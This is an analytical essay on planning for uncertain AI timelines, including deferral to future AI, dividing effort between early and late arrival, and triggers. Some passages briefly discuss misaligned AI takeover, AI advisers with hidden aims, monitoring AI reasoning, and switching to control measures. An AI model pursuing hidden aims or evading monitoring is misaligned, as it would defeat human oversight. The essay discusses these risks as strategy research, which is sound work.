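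He also objected to treating the chance of later help as a simple discount, because work on a late question matters mainly in cases where AI help never comes, so people should design it for those cases. For example, a guide to governing space should be usable by officials who have no AI adviser. Ord agreed, and neither was sure whether people today have more influence over cases with AI help or cases without it.

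### The case against deferring everything

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue against a more extreme form of deferral, which holds that the only problem worth working on now is *alignment*, or getting AI to pursue the aims people intend. According to this view, a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make all other preparation irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve every other problem.

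MacAskill and Moorhouse think some work can be left to more capable AI. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery dramatically, searching for new drugs by hand today makes a difference only until that happens. They would also defer most work on nanotechnology and on technology for shaping people's preferences, though they want at least a few experts in each.

In general, however, they expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while people and institutions speed up much less. In their example from the pandemic, the American drug regulator met to consider emergency approval of the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. The delay was possibly due to a rule that the regulator must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings, a period that smarter advice would not have shortened.

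Some dangers may also arrive before superintelligence. A political leader or the head of an AI company might use AI of intermediate ability to take complete control of a country. Whoever seized power would then control superintelligence when it arrived, so other people could not use it to restore the balance of power. AI could also disrupt how a society reasons, for example through mass persuasion, before anyone can use AI to manage the disruption.

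In other cases, the chance to deal with a problem comes before the problem does. Machine-learning researchers have influence because companies need them, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that they form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. Most of that influence disappears once AI can do the researchers' jobs, which could be in 2027 on the November forecasts. A researcher who leaves the decision to later AI may therefore have nothing left to bargain with.

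The question of who will hold power when superintelligence arrives also can't be left until later, because political terms and chief executives' tenures usually last years, and replacing someone can take months or longer. Those in charge will also rely partly on what they already know, so they may need to study superintelligence before it arrives.

An agreement to share power is easiest to reach while nobody knows who will come out ahead. The United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins the race to superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a side with a 20% chance of controlling everything would rather have a guaranteed 20% share. A side with an 80% chance should likewise prefer a guaranteed 80%.

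Suppose the value of a share of the world's resources is proportional to its square root, so that extra resources matter less to a side that already has plenty. The guarantee is then worth about 2.2 times as much as the gamble to the side with a 20% chance of winning, but only 12% more to the side with an 80% chance. Once the favourite is 99% sure of winning, it gains only 0.5% from the deal, and after it has won it gains nothing. So the chance to agree disappears gradually, and a wide lead could end it well before superintelligence exists. An AI that arrived later could do little if the two sides had made no promises. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard.

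### Space as a test case

Vaintrob and colleagues expect long-lasting deals about space to come only after the early period, when people will have much better AI advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to start work on them now. They report that countries are likely to make major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and that the last significant one has gone effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. They worry that a country or company that takes resources in space first could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance.

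The two positions are closer than they look, because one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's suggestions would also defer the question of how to divide up the galaxies. They suggest that, at least for now, no one should send missions beyond the Solar System without a high degree of international consensus. This would allow time to consult superintelligence before settlement begins, but people would have to agree to the restriction early. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a clause could pass because few people in space law are paying attention to the issue.

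The treaty's 60-year life is weaker evidence than it seems. Few countries could have profited much by seizing territory in space during that time, so they have had little reason to test the rules. A clause that passes because nobody cares about it may not survive once trillions of dollars depend on it. Adding such a clause would probably take little effort, though, and MacAskill and Moorhouse argue more generally that much preparation wastes little if it turns out to be unnecessary.

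AI welfare raises a similar disagreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse want research now on what rights AI systems might need, because early decisions could shape how people treat them for a long time. One reader of the just-in-time post supported work on the subject for a similar reason, to prevent bad norms from becoming fixed. A company can decide later on the details of how to treat its AI systems, but training them to deny having any interests may make later evidence about those interests harder to trust.

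### Whether the help arrives before the decisions

A higher chance of early AI can make the planning task smaller or larger, depending on the order of events. Suppose AI that gives good strategic advice would arrive in year five, and the most dangerous decisions, such as whether to let AI direct its own development, would come in year seven. People would then have to prepare for five years of decisions without AI advice. If the advice instead comes in year two and the dangerous decisions in year four, they have to prepare for only two years of decisions without it.

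Now suppose the dangerous decisions come in year five and AI can't give good advice until year seven. If progress speeds up and these dates move to years two and four, people still face the decisions without that advice, and they have two years to prepare instead of five. They can no longer leave part of the work to colleagues still in training, so more of the field's questions become urgent at once.

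Some decisions, however, have fixed dates that faster AI progress doesn't bring forward. An American presidential election will take place in November 2028 whether AI progress is fast or slow. If AI that is good at strategy arrives in 2027 rather than 2030, it can help people work out the election's consequences for AI policy, so they have less to work out on their own.

Faster progress can also make deferral fail by leaving people too little time to use good advice, even if it still arrives before the decision. Suppose the advice arrives two years before a decision, and leaders need one year to check it, come to trust it and act on it. If AI develops three times as fast, the gap shrinks to eight months, but leaders may still need a year.

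There is some evidence that AI is becoming useful for strategy. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* reports that AI predicted how new ventures would turn out better than people did. NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* adds that neither averaging many people's predictions nor combining people with AI beat the best model alone. Testing against real outcomes is important because an AI that agrees with experts may only share their mistakes. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) makes this point about an earlier study, which found a 52% correlation between AI's and venture capitalists' ratings of start-up pitches.

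The tournament covers only part of what a planner needs. Felipe Csaszar, one of the researchers, stressed that it was limited to a specific setting and did not claim that AI had surpassed people at strategy as it has at chess. Vaintrob and colleagues think that people can forecast simple quantities reasonably well and that finding where to intervene is harder. The tournament's method of waiting to see which ventures succeed also can't be used to score an AI's advice on preventing a coup.

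Good advice from AI is only useful if someone is willing to follow it. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026) distinguishes the strategic work AI can do from the discretion organisations give it, which also depends on verification and governance. NYU Stern warns that human oversight may make AI's decisions worse when the AI is more accurate than the people overseeing it. This is a reason for a company to let a forecasting model work alone. But a government that fears its AI adviser may have its own aims still needs oversight, and has to accept the delay it causes.

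### How the answer varies by path

The order in which AI changes different parts of society also affects which decisions people can defer. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes three possible paths.

In what Forethought calls a *silent intelligence explosion*, AI changes the world only modestly until a breakthrough lets it improve very rapidly. Superintelligence then arrives in a world much like today's, as nearcasting assumes. Forethought advises people on this path to prepare to automate safety research, and perhaps to prepare a coordinated slowdown, while leaving most other problems to superintelligent AI. The few questions that can't be left until then include how to align the AI, since it may not be aligned when asked to help, and who should control it, since whoever already does would be making the decision. A mistake on any of these questions could be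 permanent.

On the *turbocharged economy* path, AI agents of roughly human ability spread through many industries first. People learn to manage them by trial and error, and research speeds up but still needs humans. Many workers lose their jobs, governments struggle to keep up with industry, and different groups may come to power. AI would give only partial help with strategy, and that help would come during the upheaval. People would have to work out much of the law for AI agents, and ways to keep any group from gaining too much power, before they could rely on it.

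People can defer the most decisions if AI first improves how they find information, make decisions and coordinate, a scenario Forethought calls *epistemics first*. Decision-makers who use the right tools would understand their situation better than anyone can today, and large-scale agreements that now look hopeless might become possible. Forethought recommends laying the groundwork for such agreements and putting less effort into plans that depend on today's decision-making procedures. People still have to make sure for themselves that the tools inform rather than manipulate them, because they can't rely on misleading tools to reveal the problem.

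In December 2025, Forethought doubted that people should concentrate on the silent path, because AI already seemed close to being able to change society in other ways and technology rarely advances in large jumps. It suspected that the silent path gets too much attention because it is easier to picture. METR's later findings about Anthropic make it more plausible that AI research will outrun everything else, but they don't show that the rest of society will stay much the same in the meantime.

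People may also be able to change the order in which AI capabilities arrive. Forethought suggests speeding up the development of tools for coordination and safety work that contribute little to progress towards superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting data to train useful AI advisers, preparing well-defined questions for them, and removing the rules that made it hard for many American and British officials in sensitive jobs to use the best models in 2025.

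A small change in timing could greatly affect how much research can be done before a decision. In the earlier example, if the hundredfold jump in capacity comes two months before the decision instead of two weeks, researchers can do about 13 more units of work, which is more than twice what people would have done unaided in five years.

One reader of the just-in-time post went further and wondered whether Forethought should do strategy research at all, or work only on making the handover to AI go well. The reader thought the two might not differ much in practice, since doing a lot of strategy research may be one of the best ways to produce examples AI can learn from.

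## How to divide effort between early and late arrival

People have to divide the work they don't leave to later AI between preparing for human-level AI to arrive soon and preparing for it to arrive late. Focusing on the likelier case can be a mistake, because the same amount of work may do much more good in the other.

Suppose a group gives early arrival a 20% chance and late arrival an 80% chance. If AI arrives early, few people will have had time to work on the danger, and the group could cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points. If AI arrives late, many others will have worked on it too, and the group could cut the risk by only 0.1 points. On average, preparing for early arrival cuts the risk by 0.10 points (20% of 0.5), and preparing for late arrival cuts it by 0.08 points (80% of 0.1). The group should therefore prepare for early arrival, even though it is only a quarter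 as likely as late arrival.

*Leverage* is the expected good that a given piece of work does if AI arrives on a particular date. In the example, it is 0.5 points for early arrival and 0.1 for late. The value of preparing for a date is the date's probability times the leverage. When news makes AI look closer, the probabilities change at once, and the leverage may change later as other people react.

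### The direct value of extra work

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, built two models of this choice for AI safety. He called arrival within 20 years "soon" and arrival 20 to 70 years ahead "later", which puts the boundary at 2035. He left out the possibility that AI takes longer still, since work done now would probably matter less in that case. With S for the soon problem and L for the later one, the value of an extra unit of work on either problem X is

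v(X) = p(X) × m(X)

where p(X) is the probability of having to face that problem and m(X) is the probability that the extra unit solves it.

To estimate m, he needed a rule for how the chance of success grows with effort. Nobody knows how hard it is to make AI safe, and reasonable guesses differ by a factor of a thousand. Suppose the problem needs between 10 and 10,000 person-years of work, with a one-third chance for each tenfold range. Going from 10 person-years to 100 then raises the chance of success by about 33 percentage points, and going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by the same amount but takes ten times as much work. Returns are therefore logarithmic, as in the earlier examples of deferral. The chance of success is a constant plus k log x, where x is the total work, and an extra unit adds about k/x. One more person-year adds about 0.14 percentage points when the total is 100, and about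 0.014 when it is 1,000.

In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt claims only that benefits "often" approximately follow this curve. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* derives the same curve from a common way of ranking problems by importance, tractability and *neglectedness* (how little work a problem receives). The derivation assumes that importance and tractability stay fixed as work accumulates.

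The rule can fail badly for early arrival. The Global Priorities Project describes a task with a predictable part that needs 1,000 units of work. Nobody can finish it with 500 units, however lucky they are. If the work needed to make AI safe is like that, and only 500 units will be done before an early arrival, an extra unit is worth nothing even though the problem is very neglected.

Where the rule does hold, m(X) is proportional to n(X)/r(X). Here r(X) is all the relevant work that people will do on the problem before they need the solution, and n(X) is how relevant a unit of work done today will turn out to be, allowing for nearsightedness. Dividing one problem's value by the other's gives

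v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these ratios from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked, along with one more ratio for his other model:

| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of soon and of later arrival | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | Relevance of today's work to each problem | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
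| r(L)/r(S) | Total work the later and soon problems will receive | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | Work the later and soon problems have already received | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. An extra unit of work on the soon problem was therefore worth about three times as much as one on the later problem, although soon arrival was less than a quarter as likely. Most of this advantage comes from the factor of 10 for neglectedness.

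These are guesses made in 2015 by a handful of colleagues at one institute, who had discussed only the probabilities together beforehand. Still, with the other ratios at their medians, the result holds for every estimate in the table except the guess that the later problem will receive just 1.4 times as much work (0.22 × 1.5 × 1.4 = 0.46). But combining the most extreme estimates could give anything from 0.12 to 153.

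Uncertainty about r also affects the answer. If the early-arrival problem is equally likely to receive 1 or 10 units of work, the average of 1/r is 0.55, about three times the 1/5.5 obtained by using the average amount of work. The chance that almost nobody will work on a problem makes work on it more valuable than the average forecast of effort suggests.

### The value of attracting more work

The direct-value model assumes that work today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt thought this was wrong, so his growth model assumes the opposite extreme, that earlier work attracts all later work.

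Suppose people have so far done 10 units of work on the soon problem and 30 on the later one. An extra unit raises the soon total by 10% and the later total by 3.3%. If each total then grows exponentially, it stays 10% or 3.3% higher than it would otherwise have been. On a logarithmic curve a 10% increase is worth the same at any size, so it doesn't matter whether the deadline is in 2030 or 2080. The dates drop out, and what remains is the probability of each problem and h, the work already done on it:

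v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about one and a half times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt considered the assumptions unrealistic and thought they favoured the later problem. Work on AI safety can't keep growing exponentially for 70 years, and some of the attention it receives has nothing to do with earlier safety work. Growth can also reverse. According to *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the money committed to effective altruism rose from $10 billion in 2015 to $46 billion in 2021, but $16.5 billion of that came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022.

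He expected the truth to lie between the two models. The geometric mean of 3.3 and 0.66 is about 1.5, so he tentatively concluded that work on early arrival was slightly more valuable. He was more confident that neither kind of work was hundreds of times as valuable as the other, so an unusually good opportunity in one would often beat a typical one in the other. The models also suggest that people preparing for late arrival should mainly try to attract attention and more researchers, while people preparing for early arrival can work on the problem itself. The second group may have to assume a particular kind of AI to solve at least some cases in time.

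He also asked whether people would naturally put too much or too little effort into preparing for AI that arrives soon. They might put in too much because they like concrete, nearby problems, or too little because they hate looking silly. If AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon, then 99 times in 100 the people who prepared for it will seem to have wasted their careers, and even the 1% estimate will look too high in hindsight. In 2015 he thought the fear of looking silly was probably the stronger effect. Among specialists today it may well be the weaker one, now that some forecasters give even odds of very capable AI within about a year.

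### What a higher chance of early arrival does to the models

In both models the answer is proportional to p(S)/p(L), so it rises when soon arrival becomes more likely. The other ratios below stay at their 2015 medians.

| Chance of soon arrival (leaving out "neither") | p(S)/p(L) | Direct value, soon compared with later | Growth value, soon compared with later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
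| 10% | 0.11 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 18% (2015 median) | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 5 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 15 | 3 |
| 75% | 3 | 45 | 9 |

The soon and later problems are equally valuable at odds of about 0.07 (a 6% chance of soon arrival) in the direct-value model, and at odds of about 0.33 (a 25% chance) in the growth model. Below 6%, the later problem is the better choice in both models, and above 25%, the soon one is. In between, the choice depends on whether someone's work mainly solves problems or mainly recruits other people to solve them. A rise from 10% to 20% roughly doubles the case for the soon problem but doesn't change which problem is better in either model.

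The table exaggerates the effect if other people respond to the same forecast. When the chance of soon arrival goes from 18% to 50%, its odds rise by a factor of about 4.5. If work on the soon problem also grows by a factor of 4.5, and work on the later one stays the same, r(L)/r(S) falls from 10 to 2.2. The direct value of an extra unit is then 3.3 times as high for the soon problem, the same as before the forecast changed. If work on the soon problem grows by more than that, the advantage of adding effort there is smaller than it was before, even though AI now looks closer.

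Most of the dates that specialists now argue about count as "soon" by the 2015 definition. Kokotajlo's 2027 does, and Ord's median of 2038 falls three years after the boundary. Cotton-Barratt called the boundary somewhat arbitrary and said that others could move it without changing the structure of the analysis, but they would need new values for every ratio.

For the neglectedness ratio, some simple arithmetic gives an idea. Compare AI that arrives in two years with AI that arrives in ten, and count this year's work as one unit:

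| Yearly growth in work | Total if AI arrives in 2 years | Total if AI arrives in 10 years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 10.0 | 5 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 15.9 | 8 |
| 25% | 2.3 | 33.3 | 15 |

These totals leave out past work, which helps in both cases, so counting it lowers the ratio. If the field has always grown 25% a year and all its old work is still relevant, past work adds 4 units to each total and the ratio drops from 15 to 6. If today's work is equally relevant to both dates, and those are the only two possibilities, direct work should then aim at the two-year case as long as it has at least a 14% chance. Early scenarios are therefore still relatively neglected at shorter horizons, but less so.

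### How good the future is if AI doesn't take over

In Cotton-Barratt's models, success is equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Forethought's January 2026 note drops that assumption and compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, without considering how likely each is. The leverage of work against an AI takeover is how much it reduces the risk, multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Preventing a takeover therefore achieves less if a dictator is likely to seize power a year later.

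Two of its researchers, Mia and Will, each estimated the value of a future without a takeover, on a scale where a takeover scores 0 and a near-best future scores 1. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in near-best futures, and that reaching one requires success on four points. Each probability below assumes success on the points above it.

| | Mia: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | Will: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
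|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as war or an engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough powerful people have good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Those values survive reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
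| **Value of the future** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |

(Mia's probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16 rather than the published 0.14. This doesn't change the order of the dates.)

In Mia's reasoning for the top row, the middle date comes out best because waiting makes an American coup less likely but a Chinese victory more likely. If AI research is automated by 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage and China a 10% chance. She puts the risk of an extreme concentration of power at 22% if America wins, mostly because very fast progress makes a coup easier, and at about 50% if China wins. The combined risk is about 24%. By 2035, progress is likely to be slower and American institutions better prepared, so the risk if America wins falls to 10%, but China's chance of winning rises to 30%. The combined risk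 is then about 20%. By 2045, China's chance of winning is 50%, and the combined risk rises again.

Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case should work on the 2027 case instead only if they could cut the risk there by at least 1.29 points on Mia's numbers (0.27 ÷ 0.21) or 1.54 points on Will's (0.068 ÷ 0.044). To justify preparing for 2045 instead of 2035, the cut would have to be 93% larger on Mia's published numbers and 58% larger on Will's.

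Those thresholds apply when the two dates are equally likely. Multiplying by the relative probability gives the threshold for other forecasts:

| Probability of the 2027 case compared with the 2035 case | Cut needed in 2027 for each point in 2035 (Mia) | (Will) |
|---|---|---|
| One third as likely | 3.9 points | 4.6 points |
| Equally likely | 1.3 points | 1.5 points |
| Three times as likely | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |

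A change in forecast can therefore easily matter more than the whole calculation of how good each future would be. Someone who thought in January that human-level AI arriving in 2027 was far-fetched, and by November thought it likely, has more reason to change plans than comparing Mia's estimates with Will's could give anyone.

Mia's estimates of the future's value are roughly three to five times as high as Will's, mainly because Will doubts that powerful people will have good enough values. That difference largely cancels out when they compare dates, so both rank 2035 first. Their rankings aren't independent, though, because they worked on the estimates together and Will credits Mia with one of his arguments. Both also assume that only near-best futures count for much. For someone who would be nearly as content with any future in which people survive and govern themselves tolerably, the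 middle rows matter much less, and the 29% and 54% thresholds fall.

Forethought warns against relying on the ranking. Mia calls several of her numbers "illegible guesses", and both she and Will had expected longer timelines to come out best before they considered how much more influence China might have. They say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily put the shortest timeline first. They think their main contribution is the idea that people should count the value of the future at all when comparing dates.

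### Different advice for researchers, funders and reformers

Leverage also depends on who is doing the work. Forethought thinks researchers and policymakers who already know the subject well and can start immediately could plausibly cut the risk by the extra 30 to 50% needed to justify prioritizing early arrival. If AI research is automated by 2027, the field will be short of capable people rather than money, and nobody will have time to train more. More governments and charities will also have begun working on the problem by 2035, so any one person will have less to add.

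Because of the same shortage, Forethought gives funders the opposite advice, which is to focus on timelines closer to 2035. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion but can find good uses for only $1 billion a year. If human-level AI arrived at the end of 2027, the foundation could have spent little more than $1 billion well by then, and the rest would have no leverage, however neglected the problem was. By 2035 it could spend most of the money. It might also have a long time to pay for AI researchers of about human ability, which could do far more work than the people it could hire. A foundation that has a good use for its first billion this year should still spend it, since the advice concerns the money it can't spend well yet.

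Other people instead want to improve the future that follows, for example by preventing AI-assisted coups or improving public debate. Their leverage is the improvement they can make multiplied by the chance that AI doesn't take over, since a takeover would make the improvement worthless. Suppose they could raise the value of the future by 0.03 whether AI arrives early or late. If the chance of avoiding a takeover is 60% for early arrival and 80% for late arrival, their leverage is 0.018 for early arrival and 0.024, a third higher, for late arrival.

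Forethought expects takeover to be less likely on longer timelines, because safety research will have had more time and AI will probably improve more gradually. It acknowledges a serious counterargument. Today's models first learn from human writing, so they understand human values well, which may make them unusually easy to train to act on those values. AI that arrives in 2045 may be built differently and lack that advantage.

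It is less clear whether the improvement is the same size at both dates. People will understand the problems better in 2045, but those now working on AI safety may have less influence by then. Many of them work at or with the leading companies, and they could lose that access if a government takes over AI development or the lead moves to China. Forethought therefore only tentatively recommends that people doing this work focus on preparing for human-level AI that arrives more than ten years from now. Some of that preparation has to begin now.

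### Hedge or bet

In his essay for Forethought, Ord recommends *hedging* against early arrival by giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because society is least prepared for it. He strongly recommends this to governments, academics and civil society, who in his view do too little of it, but he has doubts about recommending it to the specialists.

Ord put those doubts most strongly in January 2026, when Tremlett (2026) invited Effective Altruism Forum readers to suggest motions in *Propose a debate topic*. He suggested that the community wasn't giving enough weight to longer timelines, and described its current approach as "less of a hedge and more of a full-on bet" on early arrival. In the essay two months later he was less sure. He saw a risk that specialists were betting rather than hedging, but said it was hard to know everything that people are working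 on. His evidence was that he sees many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than for work aimed at long ones. This is a poor measure of how much work is being done, because people may plead most for work that nobody is doing.

Dylan Richardson, replying to Tremlett's invitation, thought the community's median forecasts were about right and that only certain organisations and individuals had gone to extremes. Ord answered that a community can have the right median and still do too little about the half of cases in which AI arrives later. Edo Arad suggested asking where the next $100,000 for AI safety should go instead of what the community believes. Arad's question fits the models better, because leverage depends on what an extra dollar would do given everyone else's work, and people can answer it without agreeing on the ideal portfolio.

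In a reply to Ord's essay for Forethought, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that most people should focus on short timelines. He put the chance of fully automated AI research at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He also argued that work aimed at short timelines has more leverage. Short timelines are more neglected, and they are easier to target because less will have changed by then. People probably think better about a concrete situation close at hand. Short timelines are also riskier, and he thinks most kinds of work have more leverage when the risk is high.

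His claim about risk holds only up to a point. Suppose a project doubles the odds of avoiding a takeover, whatever they are to begin with:

| Risk of takeover before the project | Risk after it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 1 point |
| 90% | 82% | 8 points |
| 50% | 33% | 17 points |
| 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 points |

Two people with the same timelines can want to divide effort in opposite ways because they disagree about how dangerous AI is, even if both think early arrival is more dangerous. Someone who puts the risk at 50% for early arrival and 10% for late should agree with Greenblatt, because the project achieves more than three times as much in the early case. Someone who puts it at 90% and 50% should conclude the reverse, because early arrival is then close to hopeless and late arrival offers a real chance.

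Greenblatt also expects early-focused work to be more useful if AI comes late than late-focused work would be if AI comes early. Suppose early-focused work has a leverage of 5 if AI comes early and 1 if it comes late, while late-focused work has 0 and 3. Early-focused work is then better if the chance of early arrival is above 29%. If it had no leverage in the late case, the chance would have to be above 37.5%. Forethought describes one way early-focused work could still help in the late case, which is that researchers who come together to prepare for an early arrival form a community that can turn to other problems.

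Another commenter on the Forethought essay argued that specialists are not hedging well even against early arrival. The commenter thought they do too much safety research and too little to delay AI, even though short timelines make the research less likely to succeed in time. The commenter had also seen almost no reports on other AI problems that explain how to solve them under short timelines, and thought a pause was probably the best answer. So a community could put most of its effort into the near term and still be badly prepared for it.

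### How large the hedge should be

With logarithmic returns, it is possible to work out when a hedge becomes too large. Suppose a field can do R units of work now, and early arrival has probability p. It puts x units into preparing for early arrival and the rest into preparing for late arrival. If AI does come late, people will do another F units of late-focused work in the meantime. Assume that success is worth the same in both cases and that later work can fully replace today's late-focused work. The best split makes the last unit equally valuable in both uses:

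p / x = (1 − p) / (R − x + F)

Solving for x gives x = p(R + F), up to a maximum of R.

| Chance of early arrival | Share of today's work for early arrival if F = 0 | If F = R | If F = 3R | If F = 9R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If people will later do three times as much work on the late case as the whole field can do today, a 20% chance of early arrival justifies giving the early case 80% of today's effort, and a 25% chance justifies giving it everything. The 80% split would look much like Ord's "full-on bet" to an outsider, but it is the right hedge for people who expect a lot of help later.

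The result assumes that later workers can do the late-focused work just as well. For a research question that nobody needs to answer before 2035, they probably can. But they can't go back to 2026 to found an organisation that needs ten years to grow. For that kind of work, F is effectively zero however many people join the field later, and its share of today's effort should match the full probability of late arrival. Ord's examples of neglected projects are mostly of this kind. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he mentions international treaties, alternatives to current alignment methods, and institutions for a world with little work left for people. Greenblatt's claim that most research should aim at the near term is therefore compatible with Ord's claim that too few people are starting projects that need ten years.

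An increase in the chance of early arrival changes the split most when that chance is low. If F is three times R, going from 10% to 20% moves 40% of the field's effort to the early case. Going from 30% to 60% moves no more of the effort that later workers can replace, because the early case should already have all of it. The late case keeps only the work they can't replace, and the share of effort spent on that work falls as late arrival becomes less likely.

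Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, thinks the reasons to focus on shorter timelines are a bit stronger overall and suggests perhaps planning for about the 30th percentile of one's forecast. Interpolating between the points given earlier puts that percentile at spring 2029 on Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve and about 2033 on Ord's. Delaney calls this rule very simplistic, and it does replace a distribution with one date, but it is still a useful check. Anyone whose plans all assume a date well before their own 30th percentile should be able to explain why.

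The field can divide its effort between early and late arrival without each person dividing their own time. Delaney expects people at leading AI companies and in key government posts to focus on very short timelines, and school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on the forecast. Ord told Wiblin that people who can achieve something now should keep doing it, and that people with a rare chance to spend a decade building an institution or rising to influence shouldn't give it up because AI might come first. He objects to people treating one date as certain, and to everyone making the same bet.

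People who each reason correctly can still put too much of their combined effort into one case. If a thousand people calculate that the early case is 3.3 times as valuable and all switch to it, they may add so much work there that the last few hundred would have done more good by not switching. They could avoid this if they knew how many others were switching. A funder could find out by asking the organisations it supports when they expect each project to produce results and adding up the answers, which would also test whether Ord's suspicion is right.

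## Plans made to be revised, and how advance commitments have held up

A sensible split of effort between preparing for early and late arrival can be out of date within months. During 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder moved about two years closer, so anyone who had planned around the old date had to reconsider. One middle course between a full strategy and a series of best guesses is to plan in detail for a short period, put some effort into work that helps whenever human-level AI arrives, and decide in advance what would change the plan. A *trigger* is an observable condition, fixed in advance, at which a plan calls for a stated action. For example, Hobbhahn's plan for 2027 calls for developers to switch to control as the main defence if they can no longer read their AI's reasoning.

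### How far ahead to plan in detail

Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, described his team's practice in an interview that 80,000 Hours released in June 2026. (He was giving his own views, not the company's.) The team usually looks "somewhere between three months and five years" ahead, depending on the task. It roughly forecasts the problems AI could raise in that time and checks that it is ready for them. If it isn't, Shah's options include slowing down, pausing development and talking to governments.

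Shah doesn't try to plan all the way to superintelligence, and he thinks it would be "sheer hubris" to claim to have found every problem on the way. One of his examples is anthropics, the study of what observers can infer from their own existence. A perfectly aligned AI is a different observer from a human and might rightly reach different conclusions, so people may not be able to hand this research over to it. He would deal with such a problem when it comes up.

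Wiblin suggested that this meant thinking hard about the next model or two and hoping for the best after that. Shah answered that five years covers many models. He expects developers to be able to monitor their AI's written reasoning for about another four or five years, and his team is already considering what to do after that.

This horizon depends on the assumption that AI progress is fairly smooth relative to the computing power and labour that go into it, but Shah doesn't assume that progress is smooth over time. If AI starts doing most of the research, labour could grow very fast, and several years of smooth progress could fit into a few months. If progress becomes three times as fast, a team that looks three months ahead has to foresee what would now take nine months, with no more time to prepare. It then needs either better foresight or a slowdown. Shah doubted that such an acceleration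 was close, but he was speaking before February 2026, long before METR's report on Anthropic.

### Actions that help on any date, and actions people may regret

Some work needs no forecast. Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 405*, listed four things he had been advocating because they would be useful whether powerful AI came in 2030, 2035 or 2040:

- independent organisations that measure and test AI
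- better government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy
- investment in chip factories and electricity generation
- stronger security at the leading AI companies

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called these "no regret" actions. Most would also pass Elmore's test of working across a wide range of arrival dates. The chip factories and power stations are more doubtful because they could bring dangerous AI closer, so someone who wants a pause might regret them on any timeline. Anthropic is also a large customer for both.

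Clark was increasingly worried that powerful systems might arrive in late 2026 or 2027. He asked whether his four actions would be enough in that case, and answered "almost certainly not". But the stronger actions that a short timeline seems to call for could do harm if the timeline is wrong:

| Action | What it could achieve if AI comes soon | What it could cost if AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme security at AI companies | Less risk of hacking and of theft by insiders | Miserable working conditions, slower research, and companies abandoning strict security altogether |
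| Compulsory testing by outsiders before release | Dangerous models caught in time | Friction and a political backlash, like the one over California's SB 1047 bill in 2024 |
| Loud public warnings about specific misuses | Attention from policymakers | Lost credibility, so that people ignore later warnings |

Whatever the timeline, the warnings also risk giving someone the idea. Clark didn't resolve the dilemma. He thought resolving it would take a wider conversation in which people like him were open about the trade-offs.

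Shah would dispute the second row even if AI comes soon. Companies want to release finished models quickly, so a rule that ties testing to release encourages quick tests. He thinks a recent test of the previous model is usually enough, provided the company sets its danger threshold low enough to leave a safety margin. He makes an exception for tests of a model's inclination to do harm, because small changes in training can alter that inclination a great deal.

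A trigger offers a third choice besides taking a costly action now and ruling it out. Suppose a measure does 10 units of good if human-level AI arrives soon and 4 units of harm if it doesn't. A group could instead spend 0.5 units preparing the measure and put it into effect only if a trigger shows that AI is close. If p is the chance of early arrival, acting now is worth 10p − 4(1 − p). Preparing is worth 10pd − 0.5, where d is the chance that the group notices the trigger and completes the measure in time. Ignoring false alarms, the best choice is then:

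| Chance of responding in time (d) | Do neither if p is below | Prepare and wait if p is between | Act now if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12.5% | 12.5% and 35% | 35% |
| 70% | 7% | 7% and 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 6% | 6% and 70% | 70% |

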